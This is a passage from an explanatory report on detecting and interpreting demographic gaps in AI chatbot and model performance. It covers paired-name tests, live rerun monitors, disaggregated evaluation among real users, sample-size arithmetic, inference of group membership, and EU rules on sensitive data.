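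Searching for similar cases avoids some of this problem, but it needs a suitable measure of distance. For images, Clemont can use a separate AI model to convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a developer could do the same with text. However, two voting answers might look almost identical by this measure even if only one includes the deadline. Chatbots also vary their answers at random, so many pairs would differ for reasons unrelated to the user's identity.

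Shields are harder to adapt because they work by reversing decisions, such as changing a rejection to an acceptance, and reversing a decision cannot complete an incomplete answer. Making the other group's answers worse would close the gap without helping anyone. After a warning, it would be more useful to give the worse-served group's answers extra checks or send its requests to a stronger model.

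### Rerunning live requests

A monitor can send a user's request again with the identity cue changed and compare the two responses, so it does not need to know the user's real group. *BiasFinder* (2021) describes a way to do this for programs that classify text as positive or negative. In a film review that praises Drew Barrymore, for example, the tool can replace her name and the pronouns with "James", "he" and "his", or with "Anne", "she" and "her". If the classifier labels the male and female versions differently, the tool reports a bias.

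*BiasRV* (2021) applies the method to a system in use. By default, it creates 30 male and 30 female versions of each suitable text. That may be practical for a small classifier, but a chatbot would have to write 60 extra responses to every request, which would take about 61 times as much computation.

Even with 60 responses, the method can detect only large differences on a single request. If the error rates were 5% and 8%, the standard error of the gap would be more than 6 percentage points, twice the gap. The method would work better for ChatGPT's reading of "ece", where the difference between the names Ashley and Anthony was about 45 points and the standard error would be about 10.

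Rerunning a small sample of requests once each and combining the results is cheaper. Rerunning 1% of requests adds about 1% to the cost of generating responses, plus the cost of grading both versions. A service with a million suitable requests a day would collect 10,000 pairs, enough to measure the 3-point gap with a standard error of about 0.35 points, or less if the same requests tend to cause errors in both versions. The service can do the reruns after the user has received the original answer, so the user need not wait.

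A stored name is easy to replace, but changing a dialect or language means rewriting the request, which may change its meaning. The monitor also has to skip requests whose right answer depends on the cue. If the chatbot can send emails or make purchases, the monitor must rerun the request in an isolated copy to avoid repeating the action.

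## What can paired-prompt tests reveal, and where do they mislead?

A paired-prompt test can show that an identity cue changes a model's responses, because the cue is the only difference between the two requests. Some tests rerun live requests, but researchers more often use requests they have collected or written themselves. Their results suggest that a name alone usually has a small effect on a chatbot's responses, though the findings differ on which groups benefit. The tests reveal less about how well a model serves real groups, because people in those groups also differ in what they ask and how they write.

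The paired-prompt design comes from research on employers. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out fictitious applications for thousands of jobs, varying the applicant's name. As Eloundou and colleagues recount, the economists reported in 2004 that applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, received callbacks at a 50% higher rate than those with distinctly Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha or Jamal. No single rejection would have shown this disparity, since employers turn down most applicants for ordinary reasons.

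The method works better on language models than on employers. A tester can send both versions of an application to the same model, in separate conversations, as many times as necessary. An employer who received the same application twice under different names would probably notice.

### Running the test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse help with rental contracts to people with Black-sounding names. The tester starts by collecting real questions about rental contracts whose right answers do not depend on the user's race. The questions should be hard enough that the chatbot sometimes gets them wrong, because a name can't lower its score on questions that it always gets right.

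Tests of decisions need borderline cases for the same reason. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave models invented job applications, loan applications and medical cases. Claude Haiku accepted 50.7% of the job applicants designed to be borderline, which left plenty of room for a name to change the decision. But it approved 93.8% of the borderline loans, so a bias against some borrowers could easily have gone unnoticed.

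Next, the tester changes only the name, though it is hard to change just one trait this way. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested models that grade call-centre workers from transcripts of their calls. In one of their examples of a gender change, "Michael" becomes "Priya", which also changes the worker's apparent ethnicity. Using several names for each group makes the result depend less on any one name's associations.

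The tester then generates several responses to each version and has people or another model score them. The graders should not know which name was in the prompt for each response. Language model graders also have their own biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested them for 12 kinds of bias, including gender and race, and found that even strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

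Finally, the tester compares the scores within each pair. This is more precise than comparing two unrelated sets of questions, because a hard question is equally hard under both names. Suppose that 4% of questions lead to an error under both names, 1% only under the white-sounding name and 4% only under the Black-sounding name. The error rates are then 5% and 8%. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the 3-point gap is

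√((0.01 + 0.04 − 0.03²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

With a separate set of 1,000 questions for each name, it would be 1.1 points. Questions that the model gets right under both names, or wrong under both, cancel out.

The tester should report each group's scores as well as the gap between them because, as Eloundou and colleagues point out, a chatbot that never responded would have no name bias.

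### Telling bias from random variation

Because a model's responses vary at random, some pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name will get different decisions even if the name has no effect. If a model accepts a particular applicant with probability p, two runs of the same application will give different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 10%, that is 18%. If decisions on such applications also differed 18% of the time when the name was changed, that rate would not be evidence of bias.

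The tester therefore needs to repeat some requests unchanged, even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is set to zero. When Morla and colleagues sent an open-weight model three identical requests at temperature zero, it gave two different decisions.

Comparing more than two names creates a further trap. With six names, the probability that at least one decision differs from the others is

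1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶

For p = 10%, that is 47% even if the model ignores names, because six decisions have more chances to differ than two. A tester who compared this with the 18% from repeated runs would wrongly conclude that names made the model 2.6 times as inconsistent.

Morla and colleagues made a mistake of this kind in an early draft. They divided the range of scores across six names by the typical difference between two identical runs, and took the ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial disparity. If scores follow a bell curve, the ratio averages 2.25 even without bias. They withdrew the claim and now compare the range across six names with the range that six runs would produce by chance. In their new data, 32 of 40 results exceed chance variation under the mistaken method, and 10 do under the corrected one.

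A similar problem weakens Veldanda's finding that models' explanations of decisions differed between groups on all eight measures. Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference and tested whether the typical size was above zero. Two explanations of the same decision rarely have exactly the same length, so this test might also find a significant difference between two names from the same group.

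The differences are smaller when direction is taken into account. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by 29.9 words on average, regardless of which was longer. But explanations for racial minorities were on average only 2.2 words shorter than those for White people, which was not statistically significant. Explanations for women were on average 17.3 words longer than those for men, a statistically significant difference.

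### OpenAI's study of user names

Eloundou and colleagues applied the method to real conversations in a study posted in October 2024 and revised in March 2025. They started with about 11.4 million prompts from paying ChatGPT users, mostly from late 2023. About 30% matched one of 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, and the researchers kept 1.1 million distinct prompts. They used only the first message of each conversation, because later messages depend on how the chatbot replied.

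Six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, then wrote new responses to prompts paired with names typical of women or men, or of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. The researchers used two names per group for each prompt, which gave four comparisons instead of one. GPT-4o graded the responses in three ways.

One measure was response quality, which GPT-4o rated on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, for a random sample of English prompts. The study gives detailed results for GPT-4o mini, whose ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race. Eloundou and colleagues cite a similar finding by Morehouse and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 for cover letters and found no significant difference in quality between users. In both studies the grader was a GPT-4 model, so it may have missed weaknesses it shares with the models it graded.

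Another measure was how often a pair of responses reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% of pairs in a random sample of chats. It was highest in open-ended tasks such as story writing, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task.

These rates are low, but chance does not explain them. In GPT-4o mini's responses, pairs that matched a gender stereotype were about ten times as common as pairs that reversed one. If names had no effect, the two kinds would be equally common.

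Harmful racial stereotypes were generally less common than harmful gender stereotypes. An exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Some users would find that offensive and others helpful, so a difference between paired responses does not always mean worse service.

The third measure covered differences that nobody had specified in advance. GPT-4o read prompts and responses in batches of seven and proposed recurring differences between the groups. It then checked each proposal against the full set, and the researchers kept the statistically significant ones. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-4o judged that the response to the woman's name used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. It judged that the response to the man's name had more error handling or advanced checks in 50.9%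 of pairs. No Black-White difference was significant.

To check the grader without showing anyone private conversations, the researchers took prompts from two public collections of chats and compared GPT-4o's judgments of the responses with people's:

| Judgment | Correlation between GPT-4o and people | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian-White stereotypes | 0.75 | 68.0% |
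| Black-White stereotypes | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic-White stereotypes | 0.34 | 41.8% |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58.0% |
| More technical terms | 0.67 | 76.0% |

The gender results are therefore more reliable than the racial ones. A grader that often disagrees with people about Hispanic stereotypes could miss some that people would recognise and flag others that they would not. The researchers concluded that models from other companies did not agree with people substantially better, but Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69 for Hispanic names, twice GPT-4o's. Using more than one grader may therefore be worthwhile. The table also shows that GPT-4o and people agreed on which response was simpler only 58% of the time, which casts doubt on the finding of simpler language for women.

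Outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly because the conversations are private. But OpenAI published the wording that ChatGPT uses to pass a user's profile to the model, so other researchers can run similar tests on their own prompts. OpenAI also added internal evaluations as a result of the study.

### Which groups do models favour?

Many other paired tests concern decisions about people described in the prompt. In an early example, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) varied the demographic details in 70 high-stakes scenarios. Eloundou and colleagues interpret the results as showing an advantage of roughly 34% for women. That figure refers to odds, the probability of a favourable decision divided by the probability of an unfavourable one. If a man had a 50% chance of a favourable decision, an otherwise identical woman would have about a 57% chance.

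Other early studies found different patterns. Morla and colleagues cite Haim and colleagues, who found that names typical of Black women received the least advantageous advice across 42 prompt templates. They also cite An and colleagues, who varied the identities on roughly 361,000 résumés and found disparities in different directions.

Morla and colleagues ran their own test on newer models: Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each invented profile six names, typical of White, Black or Hispanic men or women, and collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026. To see whether any group consistently scored higher, they shuffled the six scores for each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled scores had gaps as large as the real ones.

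Of 34 combinations of model, type of decision and style of prompt, four showed a significant difference between groups after correction for the number of tests. All four involved hiring, and White men's names scored lowest in each. The highest and lowest groups differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. Ordinary variation between runs was several times larger than the effect of the group.

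The order held up on a second batch of profiles, although the evidence was modest (p = 0.028). Morla and colleagues say it is the result they would most expect a repeat study to overturn. They chose the lowest of six groups after seeing the data, and their shuffling test shows only that the groups differ, not which one is lowest.

The clearest effect on decisions was in one set of hiring results, where Claude Sonnet accepted 50.0% of applicants with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The first figure is 77% of the second, which is below the 80% threshold that US regulators use to screen for discriminatory hiring. But the model judged 24 profiles per group, twice each, so the difference is about seven decisions.

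Men also fared worse in two tests of moral judgment. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of first-person prompts that describe the same bad behaviour by a man or a woman. Models responded more punitively to men, focusing on blame, and more therapeutically to women, considering the context. A test that recorded only whether the model condemned the behaviour could miss this difference in tone.

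*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) asked models to judge 550 sentences as fair or unfair, each in 27 versions that varied the gender and pronouns. For the best-performing model, one non-binary version was 19.6% more likely to be judged fair, and one male version was 22.9% more likely to be judged unfair. These are the most extreme results among 27 versions, so chance probably exaggerates them.

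Disadvantages can also fall on groups other than men. In Veldanda's test, explanations for Muslim applicants contained fewer distinct reasons than those for Christian applicants, although this result rests on only eight templates. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) describes the general pattern for gender in its title. A tester therefore cannot assume that a model will reproduce the discrimination Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, or that its bias will favor the same group from one task to another.

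Some paired-prompt tests cannot show which group a model favours. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues changed irrelevant details in 3,000 real call transcripts and counted how often 18 models reversed a yes-or-no verdict on the worker, such as whether the worker had greeted the customer. The average reversal rate ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% across models. The rate includes reversals in both directions, so a model that marked down men and women equally often could get the same score as one that marked down only women.

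The rate also covers details unrelated to identity, such as how politely the worker spoke. Adding information about the worker's past performance had the largest effect, with reversal rates of up to 16.4%.

### Equal scores can lead to unequal selection

A small difference in average scores can become a large difference in who gets an interview. Suppose that an employer uses a model to score applicants, that group A's scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and that the scores follow a bell curve. The table shows the share of each group selected under three invented conditions:

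| Group B's scores | Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average 58, standard deviation 10 | 60 | 50% | 42% | 84% |
| Average 58, standard deviation 10 | 75 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 67% |
| Average 60, standard deviation 8 | 75 | 6.7% | 3.0% | 45% |

The 2-point gap in the first two rows is about as large as the one Morla and colleagues found. It passes the 80% threshold when the employer interviews half of group A, but fails when the employer interviews only the best few. In the last row, the averages are identical, but group B still gets fewer than half as many interviews as group A because fewer of its scores are very high.

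Zollo and colleagues' case study describes equal performance across groups alongside unequal hiring. US law on disparate impact concerns who gets the job, loan or home, so an average quality score cannot show whether a system complies. A tester who knows how an employer will use the model should apply the employer's own cut-off and count the people selected from each group.

### Test conditions can change the result

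Zollo and colleagues' other case studies concern test conditions. One examines red teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke harmful responses. The results vary with the method of attack, so an unfair model may pass if the developer uses a mild attack. The researchers connect this to "discrimination hacking", in which developers, sometimes unintentionally, choose a test that makes their system look fair.

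Most paired-prompt tests use single requests because paired conversations diverge after the first reply, and it is then unclear what the user's next message should be. Single-request tests can hide how a gap between groups grows over a longer conversation. If a model makes errors in 5% of its replies to one group and 8% of its replies to another, and the errors are independent, then after five replies 23% of the first group and 34% of the second will have received at least one error. The gap has grown from 3 percentage points to more than 11.

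Temperature and similar settings also affect the gap that a paired-prompt test measures, and users can often change them. Suppose a model recommends either a specialist or rest, and picks the specialist 55% of the time under one name and 45% under the other. At temperature zero, it always picks the more likely option, so it would recommend a specialist to everyone with the first name and nobody with the second. If the probabilities were 95% and 60%, it would recommend a specialist under both names, and the 35-point gap would disappear.

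Eloundou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and Veldanda used a temperature of zero, so their results are not directly comparable. A test is most useful when it uses the same settings as the product.

Test results can also depend on how much detail the prompt contains. Morla and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias reduced hiring disparities when prompts were simple, but not when they included realistic detail.

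### What a change of name leaves out

A name suggests more than race or gender. Morla and colleagues asked ten people and four models what they inferred from the names in their test. All of them recognised the intended race, but their impressions of social class varied with race. Two of the models also judged people with the Hispanic names to be born abroad in 70% and 100% of their ratings, compared with at most 10% for the Black and White names. If a model treated applicants with those names worse, it could be reacting to their apparent race, class or immigration status.

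Knowing why a model penalizes a name helps predict who else it will treat badly, though the cause may not matter to an applicant who loses a job because of it. A bias against names that suggest poverty, for example, would affect some poor White applicants and spare many Black applicants whose names do not suggest it. Most name lists also come from the United States, so their associations may not hold elsewhere.

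A user's name can affect a chatbot's response only if the chatbot has access to it, but writing style is present in every request. A test that changes only the name keeps the style the same. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect gaps caused by how people write or what they ask about.

Those gaps may be much larger than the effect of a name. The user biographies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested changed accuracy far more than names did, and Haq and Saldías found that dialect could affect responses differently from a stated identity. To include such cues in a paired test, the tester must rewrite the request, which risks changing its meaning. Eloundou and colleagues used only English prompts, so their test could not have detected a gap like the 16-point difference between English and Spanish answers to voting questions.

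## How is a gap measured among real users, and what does it prove?

Testers can take real requests, find out which group each user belongs to, and compare the groups' error rates. This kind of disaggregated evaluation reflects how real people write and what they ask. It requires thousands of graded cases and reliable information about users' groups, which chatbot providers often lack. A gap may mean that the model is worse for one group, but it may also arise because that group's cases are harder or because the records testers use to score the model are wrong.

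### From requests to error rates

Suppose a city wants to know whether its housing-benefit chatbot serves people with little schooling as well as it serves everyone else. The city draws a random sample of real requests, taking only one per user because a chatbot that fails on one of a person's requests is more likely to fail on their others. It asks those users how much schooling they had. A benefits adviser works out the correct answer to each request and marks the chatbot's answer, without knowing who asked.

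The adviser needs a rule for which errors count, because whether a gap appears can depend on that rule. *SONIC-O1* (Radwan, Emmanouilidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models that process video and sound on 231 YouTube videos of situations such as job interviews and court hearings. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was fairly stable across the racial groups of the people shown. But when the models had to identify when an event began and ended, Gemini 3.0 Pro gave a time span close enough to the correct one for 40.9% of events in videos of Indigenous people and 19.5% in videos of Black people.

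Finally, the city reports each group's error rate with a 95% confidence interval. These results are invented:

| Schooling | Requests | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 4,000 | 200 | 5% | 4.4% to 5.7% |
| Secondary school | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 6.5% to 9.8% |
| Primary school only | 40 | 4 | 10% | 4.0% to 23.1% |

The city has good evidence that the chatbot makes more errors for people who stopped at secondary school than for graduates. The measured error rate is highest for people with only primary schooling, but they made only 40 requests, so their true rate could be lower than the graduates'.

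### How many cases a comparison needs

A live monitor repeats this calculation continuously, while an evaluation does it once on a planned number of cases, so it can use simpler statistics. To tell an error rate of 5% from one of 8%, the number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,060

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a gap of this size four times out of five. With only 520 cases per group, the margin of error would be as large as the gap, and the tester would miss the gap about half the time.

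Measuring a small group requires a large random sample. If a group sends 2% of all requests, a tester has to draw about 53,000 random requests to get 1,060 from that group. Comparing the group with all other users, instead of with another group of the same size, lowers this to about 650 requests from the group, or 32,500 in total, because the error rate for everyone else is then known almost exactly.

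Knowing the users' groups in advance greatly reduces the grading work. At five minutes per response, grading 53,000 responses would take about 4,400 hours. A tester who can pick out 1,060 requests from each of two groups has to grade only 2,120 responses, which takes about 180 hours.

The number of cases needed also grows with the number of comparisons. Ten groups form 45 pairs, and 45 tests at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average even if the model served all ten groups equally well. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each pair is tested at about the 0.1% level. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.26 and the requirement to about 2,260 cases per group. If a group sends 2% of requests, collecting that many cases takes about 113,000 random requests. A tester who decides beforehand to compare nine groups with one reference group runs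 only nine tests and needs about 1,760 cases per group.

*TutorCaseBench* (2026) shows how misleading a small group can be. It tests language models as tutors for students who refuse tasks, withdraw or get upset. A language model wrote the dialogues from published case studies, and a tutor's reply succeeds if it matches at least one approach that worked for the real student. Averaged over 11 models, the success rate was 63.6% for the two profiles of students in Africa and 43.3% for the 318 profiles of students in North America.

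The percentages reported for Africa are consistent with as few as five test items. All 11 models answered the same items, so one unusually easy item could raise the region's score by up to 20 points. Testing more models would not solve this, because the problem is too few students from Africa. *TutorCaseBench* advises caution in comparing groups of such unequal size.

Statisticians often move small groups' scores toward the overall average, and move them further when a group has less data. Adding 20 profiles with the overall average score of 45.9% to each region would lower Africa's score to 47.5% and barely change North America's. But the same adjustment makes a small group that really does get bad service look nearly average. A cautious tester would report that the result is inconclusive and collect more data.

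### Combined groups and groups that nobody named

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found the largest drop in accuracy for users who were both foreign and had little schooling, so testers need to examine combinations of traits. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) does this for Black patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Its method, AEquity, uses a small sample to estimate how much data a model needs to learn about each group, and therefore whom to collect more data from. When the researchers collected data this way for a model that reads chest X-rays, the gap in missed findings for these patients shrank by a third.

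Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Two sexes, six racial groups and four age bands make 48 combinations and 1,128 pairs to compare. Testers therefore usually choose a few combinations they have reason to worry about, and may overlook the group that gets the worst service.

Alternatively, a program can search for that group. A decision tree, for example, finds the trait that best separates the chatbot's errors from its correct answers, splits the requests by that trait, then splits each part again. It might show that the chatbot gets 14% of its answers wrong for people who write on a phone and rent a single room, even though nobody had thought of them as a group. For free text, the program can instead sort requests by meaning and look for clusters with many errors.

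Such searches also find groups that appear badly served only by chance. Ten yes-or-no traits give 59,048 possible groups if each trait can be required, excluded or ignored. Testing each group at the 5% level would flag about 2,950 even if the model served everyone equally well. The usual safeguard is to search one half of the data and then measure the suspected group's error rate in the other half. This second measurement is a single planned test, so the sample size of about 1,060 applies again. The search is also limited to recorded traits and to clusters that can be found in the text.

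### When nobody has recorded the group

Unlike a test with paired prompts, an evaluation of real users requires knowing which groups they belong to. Asking them is the most reliable way to find out. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, call self-reported race and ethnicity the gold standard, but note that many people's answers are missing from health records, often not at random. If users who distrust a service are the least likely to answer, the evaluation may leave out the people the service treats worst.

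Researchers can also judge a person's group from their appearance. In Radwan and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted labels for the race, gender and age of the people in each video, and human reviewers corrected them. Such labels record how others see a person, so they may suit a test of whether a model reacts to appearance, but they can differ from how people identify themselves.

US health researchers often infer race from a person's name and address. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses census data on the race of people with the same surname and the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. It estimates the probability that the person belongs to each of six racial and ethnic groups. A tester can then weight each person by these probabilities when calculating error rates, so someone with an 80% probability of belonging to group A counts as 0.8 of a person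 in A's error rate.

This can distort the gap, as an invented example with 2,000 users shows. Half belong to group A, which gets 8% errors, and half to group B, which gets 5%. For 1,000 of the users, name and address suggest group A with 80% probability, and for the other 1,000 they suggest group B with 80% probability. The probabilities are accurate:

| Name and address suggest | Really in A | Really in B | Errors |
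|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 200 | 74 |
| Group B | 200 | 800 | 56 |

The estimated error rate for group A is

(0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 56) / (0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 7.0%

The same calculation gives 6.0% for group B. The estimated gap is about 1.1 points before rounding, roughly a third of the true 3 points, because each group's estimated rate includes some of the other group's errors.

The distortion depends on what causes the errors. In the example, the errors depend on people's real group, regardless of their name and address, as they might if the chatbot handled a dialect poorly. If the chatbot reacted only to the name and address, people who shared both would have the same error rate in either group, and the estimate would be exact. Inferring group from names therefore works best for detecting bias against names, and can badly understate other kinds.

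Wastvedt and colleagues show that the distortion depends on how far off the group probabilities are, on average, among people who got errors and among people who did not. Nobody can calculate these two averages without knowing people's real groups, so the researchers propose trying a range of plausible values and reporting the resulting range of gaps. In the example, the method attributes about 70 of the 130 errors to group A, when the true number is 80. A tester who allowed for misattributing up to 10 errors in either direction would report a gap between −0.9 and 3.1 points, a range that includes both the true gap and zero.

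### European rules on sensitive data

Data-protection law can prevent a company from recording which groups its users belong to. The European Union gives special protection to some kinds of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, health and political opinions, but not sex, age or schooling. Until recently, the EU's AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to use specially protected data to detect bias.

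The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, which would include a general chatbot, and to organisations that deploy high-risk systems. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from an association of privacy professionals, the change entered into force on 27 July 2026. The use of the data must be strictly necessary, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Six further conditions apply:

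- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
- Technical measures limit the reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can use the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
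- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The condition about synthetic data may often decide whether a provider can collect sensitive data from real users. A provider that suspects a bias against certain names could test for it with invented users, so it would struggle to justify collecting its real users' ethnicity. It would have a better case if it suspected a gap caused by how people write. The ban on access by other parties also seems to make independent checks harder, because an outside auditor could not simply receive a copy of the data.

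The law does not require providers of ordinary chatbots to look for bias, so a company can still avoid finding a gap by not measuring it. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected to the proposal on these grounds. It wanted stronger duties on developers and argued that easier use of sensitive data is especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. The EU's data-protection authorities were less opposed. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 they recommended allowing such use only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. A leaked list of users by ethnicity or disability could do lasting harm, but without such a record nobody can measure many of the gaps that affect these users.

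### How an equally good model can show a gap

Suppose a model screens people for an illness. In both groups, it misses 14% of the people who are ill and wrongly flags 4% of the people who are healthy. The illness affects 10% of group A and 40% of group B. Out of 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 100 | 400 |
| Ill people missed | 14 | 56 |
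| Healthy people flagged | 36 | 24 |
| Overall error rate | 5% | 8% |
| Flagged people who are ill | 70% | 93% |

The model recognises ill people equally well in both groups, and the same is true of healthy people. Its overall error rate is still 3 points higher for group B, because it makes more mistakes on ill people than on healthy ones and a larger share of group B is ill. By another measure, the model does worse for group A, where 30% of positive results are false alarms, compared with 7% in group B.

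Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that this problem is general. They considered six ways in which groups can differ, such as how common an outcome is or how it relates to what the model can observe. Even a model that makes the most accurate predictions its inputs allow is not guaranteed to perform equally well across groups in any of the six cases. A gap alone therefore does not show that a developer has made a mistake, even with unlimited data from every group.

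### Worse models, harder cases and unreliable records

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, divide a model's expected error into three parts:

expected error = systematic error + error from limited data + unavoidable error

Systematic error arises when the model has learned the wrong pattern for a group, often because another group dominates the training data. Error from limited data arises because the model's predictions depend on which examples it happened to see. Unavoidable error would remain even with perfect training, because the inputs do not contain enough information to remove it. The model is worse for a group than it needs to be if either of the first two types of error is large. If only the unavoidable error is larger, the group's cases are harder to predict.

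Both problems appear in chest X-ray models. Larrazabal and colleagues, whose study Petersen and colleagues discuss, found that a model usually did better on women when its training data included more women. But for some conditions, such as a collapsed lung, it did worse on women than on men even when it was trained only on women's X-rays. Breast tissue partly hides the chest in a frontal X-ray, so the images may contain less information about women's lungs.

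More data from a group can therefore help identify the cause. If the group's error rate keeps falling as developers add its examples, the model had not yet learned all it could. If the rate levels off above the other group's, the remaining gap may come from harder cases. However, changing the mix of training data can affect both groups. When Petersen and several co-authors trained a model to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, replacing some of the men in the training data with women slightly improved the results for both sexes.

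A gap can also come from errors in the answers that testers treat as correct. Suppose a model's true error rate is 5% in both groups, but the recorded diagnosis is wrong, at random, for 2% of young patients and 10% of old ones. The model will seem wrong for 6.8% of young patients and 14% of old ones, because the tester counts some of its correct answers as mistakes. Petersen and colleagues cite research that found the most errors of this kind in the oldest patients' chest X-ray records.

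Records that are wrong in a consistent direction are more dangerous because they can hide a gap. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a US system that used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system had spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. The model predicted costs equally well for both races, so an evaluation against the cost records would have shown no gap, even though Black patients got less help than they needed.

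The AEquity paper tested whether its method could detect this problem in a sample of 1,024 patients. When high risk was defined by total cost, the amount of data a model would need to learn about Black and White high-risk patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. This suggests that "high risk" covered different kinds of patient in each group. When it was defined by the number of chronic illnesses instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The test can indicate which of two measures is better, but someone still has to think of the alternative and collect the data for it.

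The sample may also be selective. A chatbot's provider might grade only the answers that users have rated. Suppose the true error rate is 5% for both groups. Users in group B rate 10% of all answers, while users in group A rate 10% of faulty answers but only 5% of correct ones. Among the rated answers, the error rate is 5% for group B and 9.5% for group A. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a tester can't correct for this without knowing, or assuming, how cases got into the sample. Radwan and colleagues' videos may have a related problem, because the researchers found them partly by searching for particular racial groups. The results for one group could have poorer sound or faster conversation than those for another.

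### Checking whether the mix of cases explains a gap

A tester can check how much of a gap comes from one group sending more hard requests than another. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reweighting the results for all users so that the mix of cases matches one group's. Suppose, as before, that the chatbot makes errors on 2% of easy requests and 12% of hard ones, and that 60% of group B's requests are hard. That mix alone would give group B an error rate of 8%. If its actual error rate is 8%, the mix of requests explains all of its excess errors. If it is 9.5%, 1.5 percentage points remain unexplained, and the chatbot probably handles some of the same tasks worse for group B.

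Even when the mix of requests explains the whole gap, the model could still be at fault. Developers may have neglected the requests that group B sends most often, and that neglect could be what makes them "hard". Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish poor training of this kind from difficulty that no model could overcome. In their analysis, even an arbitrarily bad model can pass the check.

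The result also depends on what the tester controls for. Requests in Spanish or in dialect might have high error rates for everyone who sends them. A tester who put them in a separate "hard" category would conclude that the mix of requests explains the gap, and would miss the weakness in Spanish or dialect that the evaluation should find. It makes sense to control for the task, such as whether the user is asking about an eviction notice or office hours, but not for how the user asks.

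De la Fuente and colleagues' election study avoids most of these explanations. The questions were the same in both languages, so harder questions or a selective sample can't explain the 16-point difference. The models also had web search, so even though Spanish-language sources may be scarcer, they could have read an official page in English and answered in Spanish. The models most likely performed worse in Spanish than they could have.

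### When is a gap unfair?

A gap is easiest to call unfair when a developer could reduce it by improving service for the worse-served group. Petersen and colleagues think this is possible in most medical applications, including those where one group's cases are harder. Those cases are harder only with the current inputs, so a hospital might, for example, add a different kind of scan for women whose X-rays are unclear. In one study they cite, further training a skin-disease model on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses greatly reduced its differences in performance between skin tones.

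Which remedy works depends on what causes the gap. Adding examples from the worse-served group helps if the training data included too few, but does little if the inputs lack the necessary information. Many existing methods train the model to have equal error rates across groups. When one group's cases are harder, such a method can equalize error rates only by making the model worse for the other group, which Petersen and colleagues consider especially undesirable in medicine.

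Some people would object that a group with worse results has a complaint whatever the cause. Knowing that her X-ray was hard to read does not help a woman with an undiagnosed collapsed lung. Pfohl and colleagues partly support this view, arguing that fairness depends on how an organisation's use of a model affects people, and that even an accurate model can do harm. A hospital that knows its model misses more illness in women can treat a woman's negative result with more caution. If it relies on the model equally for everyone, much of the unfairness comes from that decision.

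Equal error rates don't prove that a system is fair either, as the healthcare cost system shows. An evaluation among real users is best treated as a reason to investigate. The case for calling a gap unfair is strong when the gap persists on the same tasks, the records are trustworthy, and the developer could make a practical improvement but has not.

### Can it be good service to adapt answers to a group?

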